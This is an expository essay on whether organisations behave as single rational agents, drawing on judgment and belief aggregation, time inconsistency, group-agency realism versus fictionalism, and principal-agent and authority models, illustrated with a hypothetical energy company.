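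List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a restriction on members' views, which he calls unidimensional alignment, that plays the same role as single-peaked preferences. It holds if we can line up the members so that, for every statement, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is in the majority on every statement, so the group adopts all her views. Our directors can't line up this way. A disagrees with the other two about *q*, B about the link and C about *p*, so all three would have to stand at the two ends of the line.

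### One decision, two sets of beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that members agree on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows what can go wrong when they disagree, using the example of two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each scores victory at 1, no duel at 0 and defeat, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85 per cent sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

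Suppose we merge the gentlemen into one agent that gives their utilities equal weight. Whoever wins, the average of their utilities is −2. The merged agent therefore refuses the duel whatever probabilities it uses, although both gentlemen want to fight. It could accept only if one of them had more than five-sixths of the weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on members' beliefs and its values only on members' values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto efficient. The group's beliefs must then be a copy of one member's. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, considered members whose probabilities or utilities vary enough that nobody's is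 a weighted mixture of the others'. He found that weaker forms of respect for unanimity lead to some kind of dictatorship. Under a strong form, members whose probabilities vary this much can be merged into one agent only if they all have the same utilities, and members whose utilities vary this much can be merged only if they all have the same probabilities.

Gilboa and colleagues respond that a group should sometimes override its members' unanimous preferences. The gentlemen agree to fight only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about who should win. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only about options whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts. The group's utilities are then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs.

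But Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, points out that a group which averages its members' probabilities can be inconsistent when it learns something. In his version of the duel, either the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, so the averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Both then learn that the second gentleman does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its average by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the first gentleman's chance of winning becomes 0.50/0.60, or 83 per cent. If each gentleman updates first and the group then averages the results, it becomes 72 per cent. With Dietrich's utilities, the group should fight at 83 per cent but not at 72 per cent.

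Geometric averaging removes the discrepancy. The group multiplies the two probabilities of each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives 80 per cent in either order. Dietrich proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a fully rational group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average. So a group with divided beliefs could in principle behave as one rational agent. But the proof is not evidence that real boards combine beliefs this way. The group in his example also still initially refuses a duel that both members want.

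In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) respect the members' unanimous preferences but let the members' weights change. They study an agent, such as a corporation or an AI system, that acts for several people with different beliefs. For its policy to be Pareto efficient by each person's own estimates, the agent must use each person's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the agent has since observed.

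Suppose the company's production division gives the governing party a 0.8 chance of winning a by-election, and the safety division gives it 0.2. The divisions start with equal weights. If the party wins, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, which makes them 0.8 for production and 0.2 for safety. If the party loses, they become 0.2 and 0.8.

Shifting the weights this way can benefit both divisions by their own estimates, even if neither cares who wins the seat. With fixed equal weights, the company in our earlier example builds one plant, which is worth 6 to production and 7 to safety. With shifting weights, it builds two plants if the party wins and none if it loses. Each division gives its favourite result, worth 10, a probability of 0.8, so each expects 8. In effect, they have bet the building programme on the by-election. Critch and Russell prove for a similar bet,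 on the colour of a cake, that an agent with fixed weights can't give both sides what they expect from the bet.

Gilboa and colleagues could reasonably call this unanimity spurious as well. The divisions' scores add up to 10 whoever wins the seat, compared with 13 if the company builds one plant. The agreement also depends on the divisions knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing, and on the loser keeping its word after the election.

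To an outsider, the company would seem to change its goals in response to irrelevant news. We could still describe it as one agent, but a peculiar one that starts out considering production's and safety's beliefs equally likely to be right, and cares only about the division whose beliefs are right. If the divisions gave every event the same probability, the weights would never change, and Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum would be enough.

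### Patient and impatient members

Fixed weights cause a related problem when members differ in patience. A discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility a period from now. Suppose production's discount factor is 0.5, safety's is 0.9, and the company gives them equal weight. The table shows how each values two sums.

| | 10 now | 14 after one period | 10 after one period | 14 after two periods |
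|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Safety | 10 | 12.6 | 9 | 11.34 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 7 | 7.42 |

The company prefers 10 now to 14 a period later, but prefers the 14 when both are one period further off. If it plans to wait for the 14, it will abandon the plan when the 10 becomes available. Neither division reverses its preference, since production would always take the 10 and safety would always wait.

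The reversal happens because production discounts future payments more steeply than safety does, so the later a payment comes, the more the average depends on safety's valuation. The company's discount factor is 0.7 for the first period, about 0.76 for the second, and approaches 0.9 after that. The company therefore behaves like a person who is impatient about today and patient about the future, which is known as present bias.

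Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem also arises with methods other than averaging. If members have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and is consistent over time must follow a single member. Majority voting produces cycles unless the options are severely limited. In their laboratory experiments, people chose payments for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. But they were individuals weighing other people's interests, and a board that bargains or votes may behave differently.

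Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that groups can be consistent over time if their weights change. They distinguish time consistency, which means keeping to an optimal plan as time passes, from time invariance, which means ranking future payments the same way at every date. Jackson and Yariv's result requires both. To be consistent, a group that maximises a weighted sum must multiply each member's weight by her discount factor every period and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The company's equal weights would become 0.36 for production and 0.64 for safety after one period. It would then value 14 a period later at 10.6, more than 10, so it would keep to its plan to wait.

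As in Critch and Russell's result, an efficient plan needs weights that change in a way fixed at the start. (Jackson and Yariv note that discount factors are mathematically similar to probabilities, with periods in place of events.) But the impatient division has to accept that its influence will shrink. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of twin sisters who share an inheritance equally. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her share. A planner who still gave the sisters equal weight would want to take money from the patient one, which seems unfair.

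They find constant weights more plausible when one generation decides after another. Company boards with regular turnover may be closer to this case, since a new director has little reason to accept less influence just because her predecessor was impatient. If everyone has the same discount factor, constant weights produce consistent choices anyway.

### What inconsistency costs

An organisation with circular preferences can pay for a series of changes and end up with the plan it started with. Suppose our board plans to build a gas plant, and a consultant offers to replace that plan with a wind plan for a small fee. B and C vote in favour. For another fee he replaces wind with nuclear, which A and B support, and for a third he brings back gas with the votes of A and C. Decision theorists call this a money pump. A board can protect itself by refusing to reopen decisions, but its choice then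 depends on which plan it started with. Changing plans over time has similar costs, and Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups need ways to commit themselves if they want to avoid reversals.

A committee in which each member has a veto avoids the money pump without having a utility function. As Wentworth (2019) explains in *Why Subagents?*, such a committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money. Its preferences are incomplete, because for some pairs of options it keeps whichever it already has. Wentworth also argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. His main example is financial markets, where traders accept only deals that suit them, and what the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among them.

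Suppose two directors with vetoes score three building sites as follows.

| Site | Production director | Safety director |
|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | 1 |
| West | 1 | 3 |
| North | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer North to East, but they disagree about how West compares with either. That disagreement doesn't make the company indifferent. If it were indifferent between East and West and between West and North, it would also have to be indifferent between East and North, yet both prefer North.

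Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee does as well as it could. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that its members would gain from a contract. Suppose the company owns East, and one landowner offers West in exchange for East while another offers North in exchange for West. The production director vetoes the first swap and the safety director would veto the second, so the company stays with East. If each director gives up one veto, the company gets North and both are better off. When the directors don't know which offers will come, they can choose at random who gives up a veto, with the odds set so that the company ends up with West as often as before, North more often and East less often. The paper concludes that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the committee behaves like one agent with a utility function.

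The argument comes from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In his example, Alice won't give up one pepper so that Bob can gain two mushrooms, and Bob won't give up two mushrooms so that Alice can gain three peppers. If they accept both trades and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper ahead. Soares expects sufficiently capable people to find such deals, but he accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. The latter point is more relevant to predicting what an actual committee will do.

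People also dispute whether an agent with incomplete preferences must accept sure losses or miss sure gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule to avoid both, under which the agent compares whole plans instead of single steps. An agent following it could make both land swaps because the full plan leads from East to North, without forming a preference between West and North. One commenter on the paper objected that the agent still completes its preferences, just at the first step. Whether the objection is right may not matter much for two directors, since they can carry out a joint plan only if neither vetoes it halfway through.

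Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument. In their simple model, members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on each trade, and they all agree on how likely each offer is. If the production director expects many offers for West and the safety director expects few, there may be no odds that both accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make a deal possible.

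## Is an organisation an agent in its own right, or only a useful fiction?

The energy company's board can keep its judgments consistent only if it sometimes adopts one that most of its directors reject. Group-agent realists take this as evidence that some organisations have minds of their own. Fictionalists reply that it may be useful to talk as if a company were an agent, but that the only real agents are the people in it. Both sides agree that a company consists entirely of people organised in a certain way, but they disagree about whether we can explain what it does by talking only about those people.

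### The argument from consistency

List and Pettit made the best-known case that organisations can be agents in their own right in a 2011 book, which built on their theorem about combining judgments.

1. An organisation that acts on its judgments must keep them consistent, and it must reach a judgment on the main questions it faces.
2. Majority voting on each question can't guarantee this, as the discursive dilemma shows.
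3. Giving some members more weight could remove the contradiction, but it would be undemocratic and would waste what the other members know.
4. The group must therefore let its judgment on one question depend on its judgments on others. It will then sometimes hold a judgment that most or even all of its members reject.
5. We therefore cannot read the group's judgments off its members' judgments, and we have to treat the group as an agent to understand what it does.

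List and Pettit support the last step by pointing out that two groups whose members hold identical views can reach different judgments if they use different procedures. They also aim to attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than is needed to understand its behaviour, a principle of parsimony that Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, takes from Dennett.

The last step is the doubtful one, because although we can't work out the board's judgment about a new plant from the directors' opinions of the plant, we can work it out from their opinions of the premises together with the voting rule. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue similarly that List and Pettit show at most that an explanation must mention more than members' opinions on the question at hand, and that the additional facts may still be about individuals. In *What do aggregation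 results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) also rejects the argument, tracing it to an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intentions.

### Flexibility and commitment

A group needs more than consistent judgments to be an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger and form a chain into the water to save it. They act together, but Pettit does not count them as a group agent, because we could not predict from how they are organised what they would do in other circumstances. If there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff, we could only have guessed what plan such helpful people would think of.

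A company, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, so there is a fact, if a slightly vague one, about how it would respond to new circumstances. This fact should stay the same when the staff change. If the energy company passes this test, it will respond to a forecast of rising demand by applying for a new plant, whoever runs the production division. A company whose plans reverse with each new chief executive fails it. Pettit notes that we might describe a group under a dictator as a single powerful individual whom others obey.

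Pettit also expects group agents to be able to commit themselves. Someone who merely reports that she intends to build a plant, and then doesn't build it, can say either that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A company's authorised spokesperson can't use the first excuse, because her announcement gives the company the intention, provided that the members go along with it. If the company gives up the second excuse too, it has made a pledge. It can do this when a reputation for keeping its word is worth more than the freedom to change its plans. Pettit thinks that groups can pledge intentions but not beliefs, since beliefs have to follow evidence that the group doesn't control.

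An analyst can test both abilities by checking whether a policy outlasts the people who made it, and whether divisions carry out the chief executive's promises even when doing so is against their own interests. These tests don't settle the dispute, because Moen accepts that groups can behave predictably in varied circumstances and make commitments, and still calls their agency a fiction. The energy company might keep its contracts only because its managers fear lawsuits.

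### Members who vote for the result they want

*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) objects that realists overlook how members respond to the procedure. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to grant tenure (a permanent post) to a junior academic. All three agree that she should get it if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher.

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
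|---|---|---|---|
| A believes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B believes | Yes | No | No |
| C believes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority, if all vote sincerely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority, if B and C misreport | No | No | No |

If the committee votes only on research and teaching (the premise-based procedure) and everyone votes sincerely, the candidate gets tenure, although B and C oppose it. A realist would say the committee has formed a judgment of its own. But B and C can predict this result. If they care mainly about the decision, B votes that the research is poor, C votes that the teaching is poor, and the committee refuses tenure.

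Moen compares this with a conclusion-based procedure, in which the vote on tenure takes priority and the committee adjusts its reasons to fit.

| What members care about most | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Voting sincerely | Tenure | No tenure |
| The decision | No tenure | No tenure |
| The reasons | Tenure | Tenure |

The procedure makes a difference only if members vote sincerely. Otherwise their preferences determine the result, and someone who treats the committee as an agent with its own way of reasoning will wrongly expect a new procedure to change the decision. (The bottom row is less convincing than the one above it. B must want the committee to recognise the candidate's research so much that he votes for tenure against his own judgment, and calls her a good teacher as well.)

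The one-agent description can also fail after the vote. When B and C misreport, the committee's official view is that the candidate is a poor researcher, and an agent who believed this would not give her a research prize. But if the same committee votes on a prize the following week, with nothing else at stake, A and B will both say that her research is good, so she will win it.

The tenure example works without Moen's assumption that members know how many of the others support each statement. Under the premise-based procedure, a vote against the candidate's research can never help her get tenure, so B loses nothing by casting that vote if he cares only about stopping her. He needs to know the procedure but not his colleagues' views. Those views would matter if he couldn't tell which way to lie, for example if the candidate got tenure whenever the committee gave the same answer to both questions.

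Ignorance of one another's views can even make the group's judgments worse. In another of Moen's examples, a political party will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy, and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. Of its three members, B opposes cuts because of the economy and C because of liberty. If B knew C's view, he could defeat the policy by voting with C against the premise about liberty. Since neither knows the other's view, both vote against every premise to make sure the policy fails. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming, even though all three members believe that they do. We can often explain a person's false belief by evidence that was misleading or hard to get, but here the evidence was plain to everyone.

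Much more depends on whether members care about sincerity. If B would rather vote honestly than get his way, the procedure does determine the committee's judgments, and Moen accepts that we would then have to treat the committee as an agent. List and Pettit suggest that groups could encourage honest voting through a culture of approval and disapproval. Moen replies that members would need to know one another's real views, and that a majority who misreported to get the result they wanted are unlikely to disapprove of each other for it. This seems right for a party committee choosing a policy, but less clearly right for judges who publish their reasons and may have to apply them in the next case. Moen's examples show that an analyst can't take sincere voting for granted, but because they are constructed, they aren't evidence of how common misreporting is.

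Pettit answers Moen only in a brief footnote, saying that members remain ultimately in charge and that group agency doesn't take away their power. He calls a group autonomous when members' views on an issue don't determine the group's judgment on it. He favours a procedure in which members take a vote, check the result against earlier votes, and discuss which vote to give up if they find a contradiction. Pettit regards this as a group making up its mind. Moen responds that all the reasoning still happens in individuals' minds and reflects what each of them wants. If members are in charge, as Pettit says, it is hard to see what the group adds to an explanation that already includes the members and their procedure.

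The two sides still disagree in more recent work. Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, defends realism and argues that its critics ignore what realists say about the nature of a corporate agent. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that List and Pettit give us only pragmatic or habitual reasons to speak of group agents, and that group behaviour is the synchronised behaviour of people who depend on one another. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) takes a middle position that fits Moen's examples well. It defends attributing beliefs and goals to organisations, but argues that our main evidence for them should be what the members involved in the decision believe and want. On this approach, we would not conclude from the party's vote that the party disbelieves in global warming.

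### A board of accounting regulators

The International Accounting Standards Board writes rules that companies in over a hundred countries use to report their finances. Alexander and Morley use interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, to test whether its decisions fit List and Pettit's four conditions. They find departures from all four and explain each departure by facts about individuals.

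List and Pettit expect that a group's members could hold any combination of individually consistent views. But Kenneth Spencer and David Tweedie picked all fourteen of the board's first members, largely for their similar views. The members still split later, with supporters of market prices calling their opponents "dinosaurs" and being called "space cadets" in return, over whether to value assets at current market prices.

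The condition that every member's view has equal weight was not met either. The supporters of market prices dominated discussions because they had forceful personalities and, in some cases, because they were native English speakers when many of their opponents were not. Some members also wrote text for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft proposals separately from the board.

The board's rules were not always consistent either. It withdrew a proposed rule whose definition of a liability conflicted with its own official framework, but kept a very similar definition in another published rule. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the difficulty of thinking through many pages of regulation.

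Finally, members did not always decide a proposal on its merits. In 1995 the board's predecessor had three years to produce a core set of rules if it wanted the endorsement of the international body of stock exchange regulators. It copied an American rule on financial instruments almost word for word, with little discussion of its content.

Some of these findings bear only loosely on the formal conditions. A voting rule can handle every combination of views even if the founders chose members so that most combinations would never arise. A forceful speaker who changes her colleagues' minds still has only one vote. But the study shows that a board can depart from a simple count of its members' opinions for reasons we can discover by asking the members. In *A model of the dynamic of subgroup influence on boards*, Morley and Alexander (2022) later used direct observation of two of the board's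 meetings to check the assumptions of a computer model of how a subgroup sways the rest.

An explanation in terms of members doesn't always make the one-agent explanation worse. We can explain the copied rule quite well by saying that the earlier committee wanted to remain the international rule-maker, believed it would lose that role if it missed the deadline, and took the quickest way to meet it. The muddle over liabilities is harder to explain this way, because it worked against the board's aim of consistent rules.

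Whether such muddles count against agency is disputed. *Internally Conflicted Group Agents* (2026), a conference talk, argues that a group can hold conflicting sets of norms and still be an agent, because we ordinarily keep treating groups as agents during long internal conflicts. If so, the board could be an agent despite its two definitions, but List and Pettit could no longer start their argument from a demand for consistency. Treating the board as an agent would still help an analyst little, because a single utility function can't represent contradictory aims.

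### Unity in the group and in its members

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, is a realist but disagrees with List and Pettit about how group agency arises. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, so a group that combines votes may have no reasons of its own. For Rovane, a rational agent tries to decide what is best in light of everything it thinks. A group can do this if its members pool their considerations and reason from all of them.

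Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department. When it reviewed its requirements for a doctorate, some colleagues wanted two foreign languages, some wanted a serious logic requirement, and she wanted nothing beyond the dissertation. In the meetings, she set her own view aside and helped weigh everything anyone had raised. She compares this shared reasoning with how scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet to work out together what their results meant. He also told them not to arrive with conclusions they wanted to defend.

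Rovane concludes that unity in a group tends to reduce unity in its members. When a member of a department reasons on its behalf, some of her thinking belongs to the department's point of view, and what remains her own is less than a whole person's outlook. List and Pettit hold instead that people remain complete agents whatever groups they join. Rovane thinks no agent, human or group, is simply given by nature, because unity always takes effort.

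This lets us tell Rovane's kind of group from Moen's, because members who reason from a shared point of view will raise considerations that count against what they personally want, while Moen's voters will hide them. Rovane admits that her account isn't a realistic model of most political decisions or of very large groups. She offers it as a standard, so that the further a group falls short, the weaker our grounds for calling it an agent. Most companies probably fall well short, though a small team within one might not.

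### What the dispute changes for an analyst

An economist can give the energy company one utility function in a model of competition without deciding whether the company is really an agent. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects three views: that talk of group agents is a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to particular individuals such as a group's representatives, and that group agents are a dispensable device in our theories. Moen thinks all three describe legitimate ways of talking about groups, and gives the example of international relations theorists who model states as agents to predict what those states will do. Realists and fictionalists can therefore use the same model, and both have to check whether its predictions come true.

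Analysts may disagree about what happens when an organisation changes its procedure. Suppose the ministry tells the company's directors to vote on whether demand will rise and whether a rise would require a new plant, instead of voting on the plant itself. An analyst who assumes they vote sincerely will predict that the company now builds the plant. One who treats the directors as players will first ask what they want. If the two opponents care mainly about stopping the plant, one can deny that demand will rise, the other can deny that a rise would require a plant, and the company still won't build. For the same reason, the board's minutes are good evidence of the directors' beliefs only if the directors had no motive to misreport them.

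If Rovane is right, an analyst shouldn't model a truly united company alongside directors who each keep a complete and separate set of goals, because that would count some of the directors' reasoning twice. If Moen is right, the directors are the only real agents, and the company's goals are shorthand for what the directors bring about together.

Questions of blame depend more directly on whether an organisation is an agent in its own right. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members are responsible for what their group does because they control how it forms its judgments. A regulator deciding whether the energy company or its directors deserve blame for an accident needs a view on this. To predict whether a fine would make the plants safer, she instead needs to know who in the company would feel the loss and what they could change.

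## What divides an organisation that has one leader?

A company's staff can work toward different goals even when they all accept the chief executive's right to command. The energy company's goals would be its chief executive's goals if the staff carried out her orders exactly, but she can't watch everything they do, and she often knows less than they do about the decisions she is asked to make.

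### Effort the leader cannot see

Suppose a plant manager can raise output by working harder. Each unit of effort is worth 10 to the company, and *t* units cost him *t*²/2 in tiredness and lost time. If the chief executive could see his effort, she would ask for 10 units, because any more would cost him more than it earned the company. The company would gain 100 and his effort would cost him 50, leaving a net gain of 50 for them to share.

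But she sees only the plant's output, which also depends on luck. Economists call this a principal and agent problem, where "agent" means a delegate. She can pay a bonus on measured output, but the manager dislikes having his income depend on luck, and a larger bonus exposes him to more of it. In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use, the best bonus per unit is

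*b* = *B* / (1 + *r* · *h* · *σ*²),

where *B* is the value of a unit of effort, *r* is the manager's dislike of risk, *h* is how steeply his cost of effort rises, and *σ*² is the variance due to luck. Here *B* is 10 and *h* is 1. If *r* · *σ*² is also 1, the best bonus is 5, and the manager supplies 5 units of effort. The company gains 50, his effort costs 12.5 and the risk costs him another 12.5, which leaves 25. A bonus of 10 would get all 10 units out of him, but the cost of the risk would rise to 50 and leave nothing. So the best contract available gets half the effort that the chief executive would ask for if she could see it.

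Suppose the manager also has to maintain the machinery, and nobody can measure how well he does it. He is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and to divide the hours as she asks. The day's value is the number of hours spent on output multiplied by the number spent on maintenance, so four hours of each gives 16. If she adds a bonus for output, however small, an hour on output pays him more than an hour on maintenance and is no more tiring, so he spends all his time on output and the day's value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a manager divides his time between two tasks in this way, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, a fixed wage is best even if he doesn't mind risk.

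Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories predict. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to detect. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

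The result is less extreme if the manager would do some maintenance anyway. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 10, and let *k* be the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit on the other. With the earlier figures for risk, the best bonus on output is (10 − 10*k*)/(2 − *k*²). This is 5 if the tasks don't affect each other and about 2.9 if *k* is 0.5. The best bonus rises to about 8.6 if *k* is −0.5, which means that work on output makes maintenance easier.

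A chief executive who values maintenance highly may choose the wrong bonus, such as one for output, and end up with worn-out machinery. An outsider who saw the machinery might then infer that the company doesn't value maintenance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, so that the company can offer large bonuses for results in the first job without harming the second. The energy company's separate production and safety divisions could have arisen this way. Their goals would then be opposed because a single leader wanted both served.

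### Orders that change on the way down

A subordinate who wants exactly what his superior wants may still misunderstand her. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If each of five layers below the chief executive carries out 90 per cent of the intent of the layer above it, the lowest layer carries out 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the chief executive's intent. Information also deteriorates on its way up to her. Williamson drew on Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed messages and pictures along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl became a drawing of a cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version.

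If every manager supervises ten people, adding a layer multiplies the number of workers by ten but the useful work by only nine. Each worker then achieves less for the company at the same wage, and Williamson concluded that this limits how large a firm can profitably grow. A company needs fewer layers if each manager supervises more people, but each person then gets less attention. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, illustrate this trade-off with a company of a hundred workers. An order reaches the workers in two steps if each manager supervises ten people, and in three if each supervises five. If 90 per cent of the order's intent survives each step, 81 per cent reaches the workers in the flatter company. The taller company does better only if closer supervision raises the share that survives each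 step above about 93 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that nobody further down corrects a mistake. But a chief executive who visits the plants can correct what her deputies garbled. Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that loss of control doesn't limit size if workers can't tell when someone is monitoring them, though van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard this objection as refuted. In *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, Canback (2003) found that the disadvantages of scale reduced growth and profitability among 784 large American manufacturers. This fits Williamson's conclusion, but it doesn't show that garbled orders were the cause.

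A chief executive can lose control without the company gaining a second goal. If the layers of management garble orders at random, the company behaves like a clumsy agent with the chief executive's goals, and a one-agent model with some added error may describe it well. But if production managers consistently read unclear orders as permission to build, the errors all lead to more building, and the analyst has to take account of what those managers want.

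### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are worth doing. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since choosing blindly would be worse. If neither succeeds, no project is chosen.

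Suppose the chief executive has a 30 per cent chance of finding out, the head of production independently has a 60 per cent chance, and they favour the same project 80 per cent of the time. She picks the project 30 per cent of the time and he picks it 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). He decides more often, although she always has the right to overrule him. The company carries out her favourite project about 64 per cent of the time.

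She might do better by looking into fewer projects, because he has more reason to investigate when she is unlikely to overrule him. If his chance of success rose to 90 per cent when she stopped investigating, the company would carry out her favourite project 72 per cent of the time. But if they agreed about projects only half the time, the same change would lower the figure from 51 to 45 per cent. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior can even benefit from taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because they then know that she will seldom interfere.

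How often the two agree also affects what the head of production tells her. Suppose he knows something that would make her own investigation easier. If she finds out about the projects, he gets his favourite only when they agree; otherwise he gets it whenever his own search succeeds. If his search succeeds 60 per cent of the time, he therefore gains by telling her when they agree 80 per cent of the time, but keeps quiet when they agree only half the time.

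Urgency also shifts real authority to subordinates, because their superior has less time to check proposals. The company's apparent goals can then depend on how busy its leader is. Its projects may reflect her preferences in a quiet month but the production division's in a crisis, so a one-agent model fitted to quiet months could fail when it is most needed. Since the organisation chart doesn't show this shift, Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they point out that subordinates who expect a refusal won't make the proposal.

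In Aghion and Tirole's model, a contract or a company's charter can give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. If they are right, a division is independent only as long as the boss chooses not to overrule it.

### Competing for the leader's favour

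When a leader has the power to decide, members of the organisation have a reason to try to persuade that leader. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), use the term influence costs for the losses from members' attempts to sway an organisation's decisions for their own benefit. These losses include the time and effort spent on persuasion, the bad decisions that result, and whatever the organisation gives up to prevent either.

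For example, suppose the chief executive has 12 million to divide between her two divisions, and each division's share is proportional to what it spends on reports and presentations. Each gains by spending more until both spend 3 million. Each then receives 6 million and has 3 million left after its costs. If she had fixed an equal split in advance, each would have kept all 6 million.

The leader can't simply ignore such efforts, because she needs information to decide well, and the people who have it are often those whom the decision will affect. Milgrom and Roberts add that she can't always commit herself in advance. She might like to promise a promotion to whoever works hardest, but when the time comes she will prefer whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Her staff foresee this and put effort into their credentials that would otherwise go into their current work.

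An organisation can reduce influence costs by giving its members less to gain from lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts argue that promotion by seniority and small differences in pay allowed Japanese firms to involve employees widely in decisions without encouraging too much lobbying. The drawback is that less able people sometimes get important jobs. An equal split of the budget stops divisions from competing for money, but it also prevents the chief executive from sending money where it would do the most good.

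Milgrom and Roberts's main case is Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and meant to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses, while a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34 per cent of Houston's managers, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut generous pay, or that employees elsewhere in the group envied Houston's pay. They can't tell which, but on either account the trouble began when Houston came under a head office that could change its pay.

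### A coalition or a market?

Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition whose members keep bargaining and never fully settle their differences. The firm turns their demands into separate targets and attends to conflicting targets one at a time.

Suppose the energy company wants an output of at least 100 and no more than 5 safety faults. It starts with an output of 95 and 4 faults, so the production division gets its way and raises output to 105, which increases the faults to 7. The safety division then gets its way, and its shutdowns bring output back to 95 and faults back to 4, after the company has paid for two campaigns. Each campaign was a reasonable response to a missed target, and nobody had to decide how many faults an extra unit of output was worth.

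Cyert and March called the ideas of an organisational goal and a coalition "implicitly contradictory". Csaszar and Eklund believe that their recovered utility function reconciles the two. This may work for a coalition that judges every project by the same rule. But they acknowledge that their model is static, and a single fixed function would not describe a company that puts output first in spring and safety first in autumn.

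In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling went further, describing the firm as a set of contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers. They argued that its behaviour is more like a market's than a person's, because it results from many people each pursuing their own ends. On this view, asking what a firm wants is like asking what the wheat market wants. Firms can still be predictable, just as economists can predict a change in the price of wheat without supposing that anyone intends it.

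But the comparison leaves out authority. As Milgrom and Roberts emphasise, a firm's head office can replace a plant manager, reassign staff or change their pay, and nobody in the wheat market can do this. They also observe that if people could write contracts covering every eventuality at no cost, the parties would "act as one" after signing. Real contracts have gaps, so a firm needs a leader to decide what happens when one appears, and it has internal politics for much the same reason.

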